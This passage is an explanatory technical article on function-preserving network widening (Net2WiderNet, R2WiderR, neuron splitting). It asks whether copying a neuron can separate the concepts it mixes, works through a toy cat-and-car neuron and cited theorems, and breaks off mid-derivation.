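# Splitting polysemantic neurons by function-preserving widening

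## What is function-preserving widening, and why try it on neurons that mix concepts?

Function-preserving widening makes a trained neural network larger without changing what it computes. It adds units to a layer, copies the weights of existing units into them, and scales down the outgoing connections so that the larger network gives the same output as the smaller one for every input. Engineers developed the method to save training time, but it may also help interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which makes them hard to understand. Since widening can copy such a unit without reducing the network's accuracy, each copy might then be able to specialize in one of those things.

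### What a neuron computes

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons, also called hidden units. A neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a number (its incoming weight for that connection), adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols:

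h = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the incoming weights and b the bias. The result h, the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer, whose neurons multiply it by weights of their own. From the first neuron's side these are its outgoing weights. Convolutional networks, a design for images, apply the same small filter at every position of the picture, and there one filter with its output, a channel, counts as one neuron.

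What a neuron responds to is a by-product of training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the network's error on examples. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, generate an image that drives its activation up, or trace the weights that feed it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used all three methods on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many neurons with a plain meaning. Some respond to curves of a particular orientation. One, in a mid-to-late layer, responds to cars, and its incoming weights raise its activation when wheels appear at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top.

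### Neurons that mix concepts

Other neurons in the same network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. For example, neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle property common to all three, because the artificial images that excite the neuron show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

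Polysemantic neurons are common. The conference abstract *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity* mentions that they have been observed in most deep networks, including state-of-the-art language and vision models. In large language models, neurons that respond to a single concept seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret partly because their meanings multiply across connections. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between meanings, and nobody can examine these one at a time. A large positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron might matter because of cats, cars, or both. Olah and colleagues call polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their approach, which is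 to explain a network by the connections between its neurons. They don't consider such neurons hopeless, since one can list the cases in which a neuron fires and reason about each to some extent.

Training seems to produce these neurons at least partly because neurons are scarce. There is a hint of this in the layer after the car detector, where InceptionV1 sends the car signal to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another pure car detector. Later layers can still recover the dog signal accurately as long as cars and dogs do not appear together, and the network has stored a car signal without dedicating a neuron to it.

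Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents; "concept" here means a feature that a person can name. A network receives a list of, say, 20 feature values, compresses them into 5 hidden dimensions, and then has to reconstruct the list. A purely linear network keeps the 5 most important features and drops the rest. If the output has a ReLU and each feature is rare, the trained network keeps more than 5, stored along directions that overlap. Representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in the others that share its dimensions. Rare features are seldom active together, and the ReLU can filter out small disturbances, so the extra features are often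 worth the interference.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesize from this that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger, sparser one, which would represent the same features without interference. They consider three working definitions of a feature and are not fully satisfied with any of them, but the one they keep in mind as they write defines a feature as something that would have a neuron in a sufficiently large model. On that view, a polysemantic layer lacks the neurons its features would have in a larger model, which makes widening look attractive.

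Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. A network may represent fewer features than it has neurons and still store each feature along a combination of neurons, because the nonlinearity encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not force them to. Every neuron in such a layer could look mixed even though the layer has enough neurons for its features, so adding more would not address the cause of the mixing.

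Olah and colleagues describe two ways to deal with polysemantic neurons: train networks that have none, or "unfold" an existing network so that its mixed neurons become pure ones. The second is better suited to understanding a particular network already in use. Widening is perhaps the most literal form of unfolding. It replaces an overloaded neuron with one copy per concept, and each copy is meant to keep only its own concept.

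### A neuron for cats and cars

Suppose a neuron has four inputs, each either 0 or 1. Inputs 1 and 2 indicate parts of a cat, such as eyes and whiskers, and inputs 3 and 4 indicate parts of a car, such as wheels and windows. The incoming weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), the bias is −1 and the outgoing weight is 1, so the next layer receives the neuron's activation unchanged.

| What is present | Inputs | Pre-activation | Output |
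|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| One part only | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Car | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| One part of each | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The bias works as a threshold, so any two parts activate the neuron but a single part does not. An output of 1 may therefore mean a cat, a car, or whiskers next to a wheel without a whole cat or a whole car. This last case is a simple example of interference. A cat and a car together produce an output of 3, which is more than the 1 for a cat plus the 1 for a car. The four inputs sum to 4, and the neuron subtracts its threshold once, while two separate neurons would subtract it twice.

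Real neurons have many more inputs than the one in this example, their inputs take graded values, and their weights are unequal and often negative. In a real network, a later layer could also usually tell the cat from the car by the activity of other neurons. The example leaves all this out so that one neuron clearly mixes two concepts and anyone can check its outputs.

### How Net2WiderNet makes the copies

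The standard method of copying is Net2WiderNet, which Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced in *Net2Net* (2015) along with an operation that adds layers. They call the original network the teacher and the enlarged one the student. Earlier methods grew a network by adding random units, which made it perform worse for a while, and some froze the old units during that time. Chen and colleagues wanted the student to start out exactly as good as its teacher, with every weight free to change from the first step.

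To widen a layer from n neurons to a larger number q, the procedure first defines a mapping g that assigns each neuron in the new layer an original neuron to copy. The first n neurons copy the n originals in order, so g(j) = j. For each of the others, g(j) is drawn independently at random from the n originals. Some originals can therefore get several extra copies and others none, but all of them remain in the layer.

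The method then gives new neuron j the same incoming weights and bias as original neuron g(j), treating the bias as a weight on an input that is always 1.

The outgoing weights need a correction because the next layer now receives the same signal several times. If c neurons in the new layer map to a given original, counting the original itself, each gets the original's outgoing weights divided by c. *Efficient Architecture Search by Network Transformation* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the new layer map to original neurons 1, 2, 1 and 1. Original neuron 1 now appears three times, so the outgoing weights of each copy are a third of their original values. Original neuron 2 appears once, so its outgoing weights stay the same.

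The output stays the same because all c copies have the same incoming weights and bias, so they have the same pre-activation and the same activation h on every input. If the original neuron's outgoing weight was v, each copy gets v/c, and the next layer receives c × (v/c) × h = v × h, as before. This holds for any nonlinearity that each neuron applies to its own pre-activation, whereas the related operation for adding layers works only with some nonlinearities, including ReLU. The copies don't need equal shares of the outgoing weight. Any shares that add up to v would preserve the output, including v for one copy and 0 for the rest.

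If two consecutive layers both grow, the weights between them are both copied for the new neurons in the upper layer and divided among the new neurons in the lower layer.

In a convolutional network the mapping works on whole channels, so a copied channel takes its original's entire filter, across all positions and input channels. Batch normalisation standardises each neuron's pre-activation over a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned scale. These scales must follow the same mapping g as the weights, or a new neuron might combine one original's weights with another's scale and match neither. Where a network joins the outputs of two layers end to end, the mapping must account for the shifted positions. Cai and colleagues extended the rules to DenseNet, where every layer feeds all later ones, so the division must be applied in every later layer that receives the duplicated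 signal. The principle is the same in each case, but a careless implementation can break the guarantee that widening preserves the network's function.

To widen the cat-and-car neuron, we add one copy with the same incoming weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and bias −1, and give each of the two neurons an outgoing weight of ½ instead of the original 1. For a cat, both neurons have activation 1, so the next layer receives ½ + ½ = 1. It also receives 1 for a car or for one part of each, and 1½ + 1½ = 3 for a cat and a car together. The output is unchanged for every row of the table.

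In practice, Chen and colleagues also recommend adding a small amount of noise to the incoming weights of every copy except the first, unless training already includes some randomness that treats identical neurons differently, such as dropout (the random switching-off of neurons). Without either, identical copies would receive identical updates and the extra width would be wasted. The noise means the widened network no longer matches the original exactly, so Chen and colleagues accept a brief dip in performance. For example, if the second cat-and-car neuron has incoming weights (1.02, 0.97, 1.01, 0.99), its activation is 0.99 for a cat and 1.00 for a car. The two copies together then yield 0.995 instead of 1 for a cat, 2.995 instead of 3 for a cat and a car, and 0.01 instead of 0 for a pair of cat's eyes alone.

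### An experiment about speed

Chen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a batch-normalised version of Inception, a close relative of the network in which Olah and colleagues later studied neuron 4e:55. To make the teacher, they multiplied the number of channels in every layer of the Inception modules by √0.3, which reduced it to about 55% of the standard number. Most layers kept about 30% of their parameters, because both their input and output channels had shrunk. They trained this narrow network, widened it to standard size with Net2WiderNet, and continued training. For comparison, they trained a standard network from random weights and also widened the teacher by adding random weights instead of copies.

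The student made from copies converged faster than either. It reached roughly its final validation accuracy after about 3 million minibatches (the small groups of examples that training processes at each step), and the network trained from scratch needed about 2 million more to get there. The final accuracy was the same. The method saves training only if the teacher already exists. Chen and colleagues had in mind a team that trains one model after another and does not want to start from scratch each time. Two years later, Cai and colleagues used the method in an automatic search for good architectures. Their search widened and deepened existing networks and ran on 5 graphics processors, while an earlier search had used 800.

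The experiment measured accuracy over training time, and nobody examined what any neuron responded to before or after widening, so it gives no direct evidence about concepts. But a standard-size network made up of exact duplicates can compute nothing that its narrow teacher could not. A student that reaches the accuracy of a standard network has therefore probably put its extra neurons to some use, and its copies have probably stopped being duplicates. The accuracy curves cannot show how the copies differ. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, one copy might come to specialize in cats and the other in cars, or the two might differ only in how they respond to the angle of the light.

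### Widening transformers

Recent work applies the same idea to transformers, the architecture of current language models, which alternate layers of ordinary neurons with attention layers made up of parallel parts called heads. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) widens a language model by duplicating neurons and dividing their output weights by the growth factor, just as Net2WiderNet does. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) grows vision transformers one attention head at a time. Each new head copies the projections an existing head uses to read its input, but its output weights start at zero, so it contributes nothing until training changes them. This is the unequal division mentioned above, in which the old part keeps all of the output weight. In mixture-of-experts models, where each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts,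 *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) copies whole experts and adds a little noise in the hope that they will specialise.

In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in general that copying and rescaling leaves the function unchanged, and give rules for how much noise to add at a given width. They quadrupled the width of a small fully connected network and doubled that of an image classifier and a GPT-2 language model. All three trained faster and reached a lower training loss than equally wide networks that started from random weights. However, the widened image classifier did worse on held-out data than the one trained from scratch, so the training advantage does not always carry over to new examples.

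Growing a large model from a small one "remains largely absent from production pipelines", according to *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026), which compared methods on GPT-2-style models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gain, and the advantage shrank with a larger growth factor or more further training. Surprisingly, the network's function did not need to be preserved exactly. A cruder method that shrinks all the old weights, sets the new ones to zero and adds noise to all of them consistently beat Net2Net, even though it disrupts the network's output at the start. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) takes it as established that a widened network can inherit the smaller one's function, and studies how to choose among several widened candidates when little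 further training is possible.

These results count against function preservation as a training trick, but they matter much less for interpretability. An engineer who wants a better model can accept losing the old function, but someone who widens a network to understand it has reason to preserve that function, because they may learn little about the original from clean concepts in a network that computes something else.

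### Three tests for any split

Because of that difference in purpose, the first test is whether the output stays the same for every input, including unusual ones. For the cat-and-car neuron, the outputs must still be 1, 1, 1 and 3, and 0 for a single part or for nothing. Nobody can try every input to a real network, so the evidence is either a proof from the weights, like the one for Net2WiderNet, or a measurement on a sample. Measuring accuracy gives much weaker evidence than a proof, because two networks can be right equally often and still disagree about individual images.

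The second test is whether the copies respond differently to inputs, which different weights alone don't guarantee. A neuron with incoming weights (2, 2, 2, 2) and bias −2 has twice the activation of the original cat-and-car neuron on every input, so with half the outgoing weight it has exactly the same effect on the next layer. Copies pass this test only if the ratio of their activations varies across inputs, so that some inputs activate one copy relatively more and others activate the other.

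The last question is whether each copy responds to only one concept. In the example the labels are given, and a cat neuron would have to be active for a cat and stay at zero for a car. In a trained network someone has to establish the labels, and the evidence is never quite complete. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors detect curves, including tests with artificial images and a hand-built replica, but still allowed that some rare second stimulus might activate them too. Looking only at the images that excite a neuron most strongly gives much weaker evidence, because a second concept that activates it moderately may never appear among them.

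Exact copies pass the first test perfectly. They fail the second because equal weights and biases give equal activations on every input, and failing the second means they also fail the third. With a little noise added, the copies barely pass the second test and do slightly worse on the first. The perturbed neuron above is no closer to passing the third, since its activation is 0.99 for a cat and 1.00 for a car.

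## Why are exact copies as polysemantic as the original?

Exact copies always fire together, because a neuron's activation depends only on its inputs, incoming weights and bias. The original and every copy compute h(x) = ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the list of the previous layer's activations and w·x is short for w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ. They all receive the same x, because widening a layer doesn't change the earlier layers. The formula doesn't include the outgoing weights, so the way they are divided can't affect the activation. As *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) points out, after a duplication every neuron in the smaller network has the same activation as its counterpart in the larger one.

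Any measure computed from activations therefore gives the same value for each copy. The images that activate one copy most strongly also activate the other most strongly. A selectivity score might be a neuron's average activation for cats minus its average for cars, divided by the sum of the two. A pure cat neuron scores 1, while the cat-and-car neuron and its copies each score (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. An explanation score measures how well a written description, such as "fires for cats", predicts a neuron's activations. This description fails on the car images for both copies.

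Artificial images can make exact copies of a neuron appear to respond to different things. A researcher who generates an image to strongly activate a neuron usually starts from random noise, and if the neuron is polysemantic, one run may produce a cat and the next a car. Running the search once per copy could therefore produce a cat for one copy and a car for the other, even though both compute the same function. Repeating the search several times for each copy, or comparing the copies' activations on the same images, would expose the mistake.

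### Counting neurons after copying

Copying can also raise the number of monosemantic neurons without separating any features. Suppose a layer has 10 neurons, of which 2 are monosemantic. If we add four copies of each of those two, 10 of the layer's 18 neurons are monosemantic, so their share rises from 20% to 56% even though the eight polysemantic neurons are unchanged.

Net2WiderNet picks the neurons to copy at random, so the share of monosemantic neurons stays at 20% on average, but a single draw can easily be misleading. When it widens this layer from 10 neurons to 20, about one draw in eight leaves at least 30% of the neurons monosemantic.

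Removing the redundancy before counting fixes this. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that merges neurons with equal incoming weights by adding up their outgoing weights, deletes any neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, and repeats until neither step applies. In a ReLU network, one should also merge neurons whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other, since their activations always have the same ratio. The procedure reduces the layer of 18 neurons to the original 10, 2 of which are monosemantic.

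The step that deletes neurons matters because we could otherwise produce single-concept neurons just by adding ones the network doesn't use. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to enlarge a network without changing its function: copying units, adding units that always output zero, and adding units with any incoming weights but zero outgoing weights. With the third method, we could put a perfect cat neuron next to the cat-and-car neuron, with incoming weights (1, 1, 0, 0), bias −1 and outgoing weight 0. The new neuron passes every activation test for a single concept, but the network doesn't use it, so the output stays the same.

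### Dividing the outgoing weights by destination

A neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer, with a separate outgoing weight for each. Fukumizu and colleagues only require the copies' weights to each of those neurons to add up to the original weight. The split can differ from one receiving neuron to the next, so one copy can feed some of them while another feeds the rest.

Suppose the cat-and-car neuron feeds a "cat" output and a "car" output, each with weight 1. We make one exact copy, then give one neuron the outgoing weights (1, 0), so it affects only the cat output, and the other (0, 1), so it affects only the car output. The network's function stays the same because each output still receives h(x) once.

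After this division, the copies affect different outputs but still fire for the same inputs. The copy that feeds the cat output has activation 1 for both cats and cars, so a photograph of a car still raises the cat output by 1. The original network had the same problem and presumably relied on other neurons to correct it, such as a wheel detector with a negative weight to the cat output. Those corrections are still necessary after the division.

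The division also gives a researcher no information that wasn't already in the original outgoing weights. Deleting the neuron that feeds the car output has the same effect as setting one outgoing weight of the original neuron to zero. The division may make a diagram of the network tidier, and it may also matter for training. Updates to a neuron's incoming weights depend on its outgoing weights, so these two copies would no longer get identical updates.

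### Could an exact replacement use different incoming weights?

So far, every copy has kept the original's incoming weights. Another approach would replace the neuron with units whose incoming weights differ but whose contributions still sum to the original's for every input. For ReLU neurons, geometry allows very few such replacements.

A neuron's activation, plotted over the space of its inputs, forms a surface. The surface is flat at height zero where the pre-activation w·x + b is negative, and rises at a constant slope where it is positive. It bends only where w·x + b = 0, which is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane in general.

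Suppose several ReLU units replace the neuron, whose outgoing weight is v. Unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and outgoing weight vᵢ. Crossing its hyperplane at a right angle changes the slope of the combined output by vᵢ‖wᵢ‖, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The change is the same whichever side of the hyperplane the unit is active on. If no two units share a hyperplane and no outgoing weight is zero, the sum bends along every unit's hyperplane, as *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) proves. A unit with a new hyperplane therefore adds a bend that the original neuron doesn't have.

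Other units could cancel the extra bend only if they shared the new hyperplane and their slope changes brought the total to zero, which would require some negative outgoing weights. If all the outgoing weights are positive, every unit that bends must bend along the original hyperplane, so its incoming weights and bias are a multiple of the original's. The ratio of its cat weights to its car weights is therefore unchanged.

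Negative outgoing weights let us add units with other hyperplanes, but however many we add, at least one unit must have the original hyperplane. This is because the slope changes along that hyperplane must add up to v‖w‖, which is not zero.

In the example, the original neuron bends where all four inputs add up to 1, while a pure cat neuron with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and bias −1 bends where the two cat inputs add up to 1. If a wheel is half visible (x₃ = ½), the original starts to fire once the cat inputs total ½, but the cat neuron still starts at 1. The original's threshold for cats depends on the car inputs, and an exact replacement has to reproduce that dependence.

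### Reversed units and linear terms

There is one real loophole. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that three things fully determine the function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer: its hyperplanes, the slope change across each, and the linear formula that holds in any one region between them. Which side of its hyperplane a unit is active on isn't among them. A unit may therefore face the other way, as long as something else makes up the difference, which is a linear term:

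ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

Units that never switch off can supply this term. If the previous layer ends in a ReLU, its outputs are never negative, so a unit with no negative incoming weights and a bias of 0 passes on a weighted sum of them.

For the cat-and-car neuron, this gives an exact replacement with three units, each with outgoing weight 1. The cat-part unit computes x₁ + x₂, the car-part unit computes x₃ + x₄, and the reversed unit has incoming weights (−1, −1, −1, −1) and bias 1. We also lower the bias of the next layer by 1.

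| What is present | Cat-part unit | Car-part unit | Reversed unit | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One cat part only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One part of each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The last column matches the original neuron in every row, and it also matches for graded inputs. Two of the three units respond to only one concept, which looks like the separation we wanted.

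However, those two units don't detect anything. They add up signals that were already separate in the previous layer, and a single whisker activates the cat-part unit. The reversed unit makes the decision about whether enough parts are present, and it mixes the concepts as thoroughly as the original did, since a cat and a car both reduce it to zero. The cat-part unit is also misleading when read alone. If a cat's eyes go from absent to half visible, its activation rises by ½, but the reversed unit's falls by ½ and the output stays at 0. So the loophole relocates the mixing to another unit. (Dividing the weights before a single shared nonlinearity is a separate construction, which needs a different kind of layer.)

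Apart from such linear combinations, there are few ways to change the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer without changing its function. Barring coincidences among the weights, two such networks with the same size and function differ only in the order of their neurons and in positive rescaling. According to Gegenfurtner and colleagues, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) is one of two works that classify all the cases.

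### When later layers can change too

The argument so far covers only cases where nothing beyond the layer in question changes except a bias. In a deeper network, changes in one layer can sometimes make up for changes in another. The neuron's hyperplane lies in the space of the previous layer's activations. In the space of the network's inputs, it can look like a folded sheet, which *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) calls a bent hyperplane. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that the next layer can hide a bent hyperplane.

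Suppose the cat-and-car neuron feeds only one later neuron, which subtracts 2 from the activation it receives and applies a ReLU. This later neuron has activation 1 when a cat and a car are both present, and 0 in the example's other cases. Now we change the first neuron's bias from −1 to −2 and let the later neuron subtract 1 instead of 2. This moves the first neuron's hyperplane, but the output stays the same because the later neuron outputs 0 near the bend.

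The boundary is hidden only if every neuron in the next layer gives this neuron a positive weight, gives none of the others a positive weight, and has no positive bias. This condition is hard to meet in a wide layer. Even then, if the next layer has at least two neurons, the hyperplane can shift but not turn, so the weights stay at (1, 1, 1, 1) up to scale. The direction can also change only if the next layer has a single neuron. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove this for networks with two hidden layers, where the first is no wider than the input and there are no coincidences among the weights. They expect a complete description of wider or deeper networks to be considerably harder, so some unknown form of compensation is still possible in those networks.

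### Smooth nonlinearities

The hyperplane argument depends on the sharp bend of the ReLU, but in the cases that mathematicians have worked out, smooth nonlinearities allow no more freedom in how to widen a network without changing its function. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) studied networks with one hidden layer, one output and the tanh nonlinearity, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. They asked how a network with one extra neuron can compute the same function as a smaller network in which every neuron is needed.

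Using an earlier theorem by Héctor Sussmann, they found only three ways. The network can contain a neuron with zero outgoing weight, a neuron with zero incoming weights that contributes a constant, or two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are equal or opposite. An opposite pair is no more specialised than an equal one, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two activations differ only in sign. When the incoming weights and biases are equal, the pair's outgoing weights must add up to the original's, as in Net2WiderNet.

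Şimşek and colleagues extend this analysis to any number of extra neurons. They start from the smallest network that fits a target function perfectly, assuming it is unique up to the order of its neurons. For a class of smooth nonlinearities, they prove that every wider network with a perfect fit contains one or more copies of each neuron in the small network, and that the copies' outgoing weights add up to the original neuron's. Any remaining neurons fall into groups that share incoming weights and have outgoing weights that add up to zero. The theorem does not cover ReLU, the ordinary sigmoid or softplus, because these have further symmetries.

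They also trained 50 networks with 10 hidden neurons each to reproduce the output of a network with 4, using a nonlinearity that meets the theorem's conditions. All 50 reached an error below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the original 4 or a surplus neuron with no net effect. The surplus neurons included 34 with zero outgoing weight and 54 in pairs that cancel. Nobody labelled the concepts in these small networks, but if one of the 4 neurons had been polysemantic, all its copies would have been too.

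### Adding units that cancel

Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, introduced R2WiderR, a practical widening method that also uses surplus neurons that cancel. It is part of a set of methods called R2R. R2WiderR adds channels in pairs. Both members of a pair get the same incoming weights and bias, which the engineer may choose freely, and opposite outgoing weights. If both have activation u and their outgoing weights are k and −k, the next layer receives ku − ku = 0 from the pair. The existing neurons' weights don't change, whereas Net2WiderNet has to rescale them.

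We can freely choose the incoming weights of added neurons whose outputs cancel, but this doesn't separate the concepts. Suppose we add two identical neurons that respond only to cats, with outgoing weights 5 and −5. For a cat, the next layer receives 5 − 5 = 0 from the pair and 1 from the original neuron. The output is right for every input because the pair contributes nothing, so the next layer still gets its whole signal from the cat-and-car neuron, which is as mixed as before. The reduction procedure of Şimşek and colleagues would remove both cat neurons.

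To move the response to cats from the original neuron to the new ones, we could change the new neurons' outgoing weights to 6 and −5, for a net weight of 1. We would then have to subtract the cat neuron's activation from the original's contribution. The remainder is 0 for a cat and 1 for a car, as we want. But it bends along two hyperplanes, the original's and the cat neuron's, so no single ReLU neuron can compute it.

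Painter trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, then widened its first layer from 16 filters to 32 and continued training. The original 16 filters mostly survived, unless the new weights started much larger than the old ones. The new filters learned their own orientations, but many were noisy and some pairs stayed quite symmetrical, so Painter later suggested adding a little noise. He judged all this from images of the filters. The experiment is weak evidence about neurons that mix cats with cars, because first-layer filters respond to edges and colours. Still, the result is consistent with the algebra, in which adding cancelling units provides new weights to train but no particular reason for the existing neurons to change.

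### Exact on all inputs, or exact on the data

All these results require the output to match for every possible input. The theorem of Şimşek and colleagues, for example, assumes data that cover the whole input space. A real dataset is finite, so a replacement that matches the original on every example may still have extra bends where there are no examples.

The cat-and-car neuron can be split into a cat neuron with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and a car neuron with weights (0, 0, 1, 1), each with bias −1 and outgoing weight 1. If the dataset contains only whole cats, whole cars, single parts and empty scenes, their summed outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same as the original's, and each neuron responds to one concept. The split gives 0 instead of 1 when one cat part and one car part are present, and 2 instead of 3 when a whole cat and a whole car appear together.

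An output of 0 for whiskers next to a wheel may be preferable if the goal is to get clean concepts, since the original's output of 1 was interference. But if the goal is to explain the original network, the change loses part of its behaviour, perhaps the part that matters most on unusual images.

Even on ordinary data, such as a picture of a car, the split matches the original only if the cat inputs are exactly zero, which they seldom are in real activations. If something in the picture looks slightly like an eye, so that the inputs are (0.2, 0, 1, 1), the original gives 1.2 and the split gives 1.

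## Does further training pull the copies apart by concept?

Exact copies of a neuron stay identical during further training unless something treats them differently. If something does, training can separate them by concept, but only where mixing the concepts raises the loss, the number that measures the network's errors on its training examples. Networks tend to combine concepts that seldom occur together, and mixing those raises the loss only slightly, so the pressure to separate is often weak in the neurons one would want to split.

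### Why exact copies stay alike

Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each weight) and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a neuron's incoming weights, the gradient on one example is the product of four factors: the error signal from the next layer, the neuron's outgoing weight, the slope of the nonlinearity at the neuron's pre-activation, and the inputs.

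Further training doesn't separate exact copies that have equal outgoing weights. Exact copies have the same inputs and the same slope, and they get the same error signal because the next layer adds their signals together, so only their outgoing weights can differ. *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (Liu, Wu and Wang, 2019) shows that a copy with a given share of the original's outgoing weight receives the same share of the original's gradient for its incoming weights. Copies with equal outgoing weights therefore get equal updates to their incoming weights. Their outgoing weights also get equal updates, because those updates depend only on the error signal and the activation. The copies are still identical after the step, so the same reasoning applies to the next one. Shuffling the training examples doesn't help, because both copies process the same examples in the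 same order.

For example, two copies of the cat-and-car neuron might each have incoming weights (1, 1, 1, 1), bias −1 and outgoing weight ½. The next training image is a cat, and the loss is ½(y − 2)², where y is the signal that the next layer receives. Here y is 1, so increasing it would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the incoming weights of both copies become (1.05, 1.05, 1, 1), both biases become −0.95 and both outgoing weights become 0.6. The copies are still identical, and both now respond slightly more strongly to cats than to cars.

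### What breaks the tie

The noise that Chen and colleagues recommend gives the copies different activations and slopes, so they receive different updates from the start. Dropout also makes their updates differ at any step where it switches off only one of the copies.

Unequal outgoing weights usually break the symmetry between the copies too. If the two copies in the example have outgoing weights ¾ and ¼, the same cat image moves their incoming weights to (1.075, 1.075, 1, 1) and (1.025, 1.025, 1, 1). Both copies have moved towards cats, the first three times as far as the second. The unequal weights make the copies learn at different speeds, and any specialisation has to develop later.

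In one exception, copies of unequal size remain copies throughout training. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, study networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number, such as ReLU networks without biases. To split a neuron, they multiply both the incoming and outgoing weights of each copy by its own coefficient, with the squares of the coefficients adding up to 1. With coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, the copies contribute 0.36 and 0.64 of the original signal, so the output stays the same.

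They then prove that the wide network follows the small one throughout gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At every moment, each copy equals its coefficient times the corresponding neuron in the small network. This is because the gradient on a copy's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, and the gradient on its outgoing weight is proportional to its activation. The outgoing weight and the activation both scale with the coefficient, so a copy 0.6 times as large gets updates 0.6 times as large and stays in proportion. A network widened in this way would gain nothing from its extra width, however long it trained.

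The proof covers binary classification with a smooth loss, for both shallow and deep networks. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of networks with biases. Adam, a common optimiser, would also destroy the proportion between the large and the small copy, because it rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients and so would give both copies steps of similar size.

New units that start from random weights already differ from one another, unlike copies, but many soon stop contributing. In the 2026 conference paper *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion*, Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues trained small ReLU networks with one hidden layer and then doubled the number of hidden neurons. After five more passes through MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, between 82% and 93% of the randomly initialised new neurons output zero for every image.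 On pictures of clothing, the share was between 43% and 52%. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every example gets no gradient, because its slope is zero, so it cannot recover.

Their remedy gives each new neuron a small, learned part of the weights of every existing neuron in the layer before normal training resumes. None of the new neurons then became inactive. Exact copies of an active neuron would not start out inactive, since they are active whenever the original is, but Chatzis and colleagues did not test them. They measured inactivity, loss and accuracy, but not which concepts the neurons represented. A neuron that starts with part of every existing neuron's weights also seems unlikely to end up representing a single concept.

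### Which way the copies move

Once the copies can differ, the result depends on the direction in which training moves them. Liu and colleagues worked out which direction lowers the loss fastest. Splitting units during training was already an old practice. They cite Mike Wynne-Jones's *Node splitting* (1992) and describe most earlier methods as heuristic or purely random. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, Yoon and others (2017) duplicated units that had drifted too far during a new task, so one copy could keep its old role. This protects a unit's old meaning from a new one but doesn't separate two meanings the unit already has.

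Liu and colleagues replace a neuron with several copies. Each copy carries a positive share qᵢ of the outgoing weight, and the shares add up to 1. The incoming weights of copy i are w + ε(μ + δᵢ), where ε is a small step size, μ is a movement common to all copies, and δᵢ is the copy's own departure from it. The departures cancel on average, so that Σ qᵢδᵢ = 0. Their Theorem 2.2 divides the change in the loss into two parts, apart from terms of order ε³:

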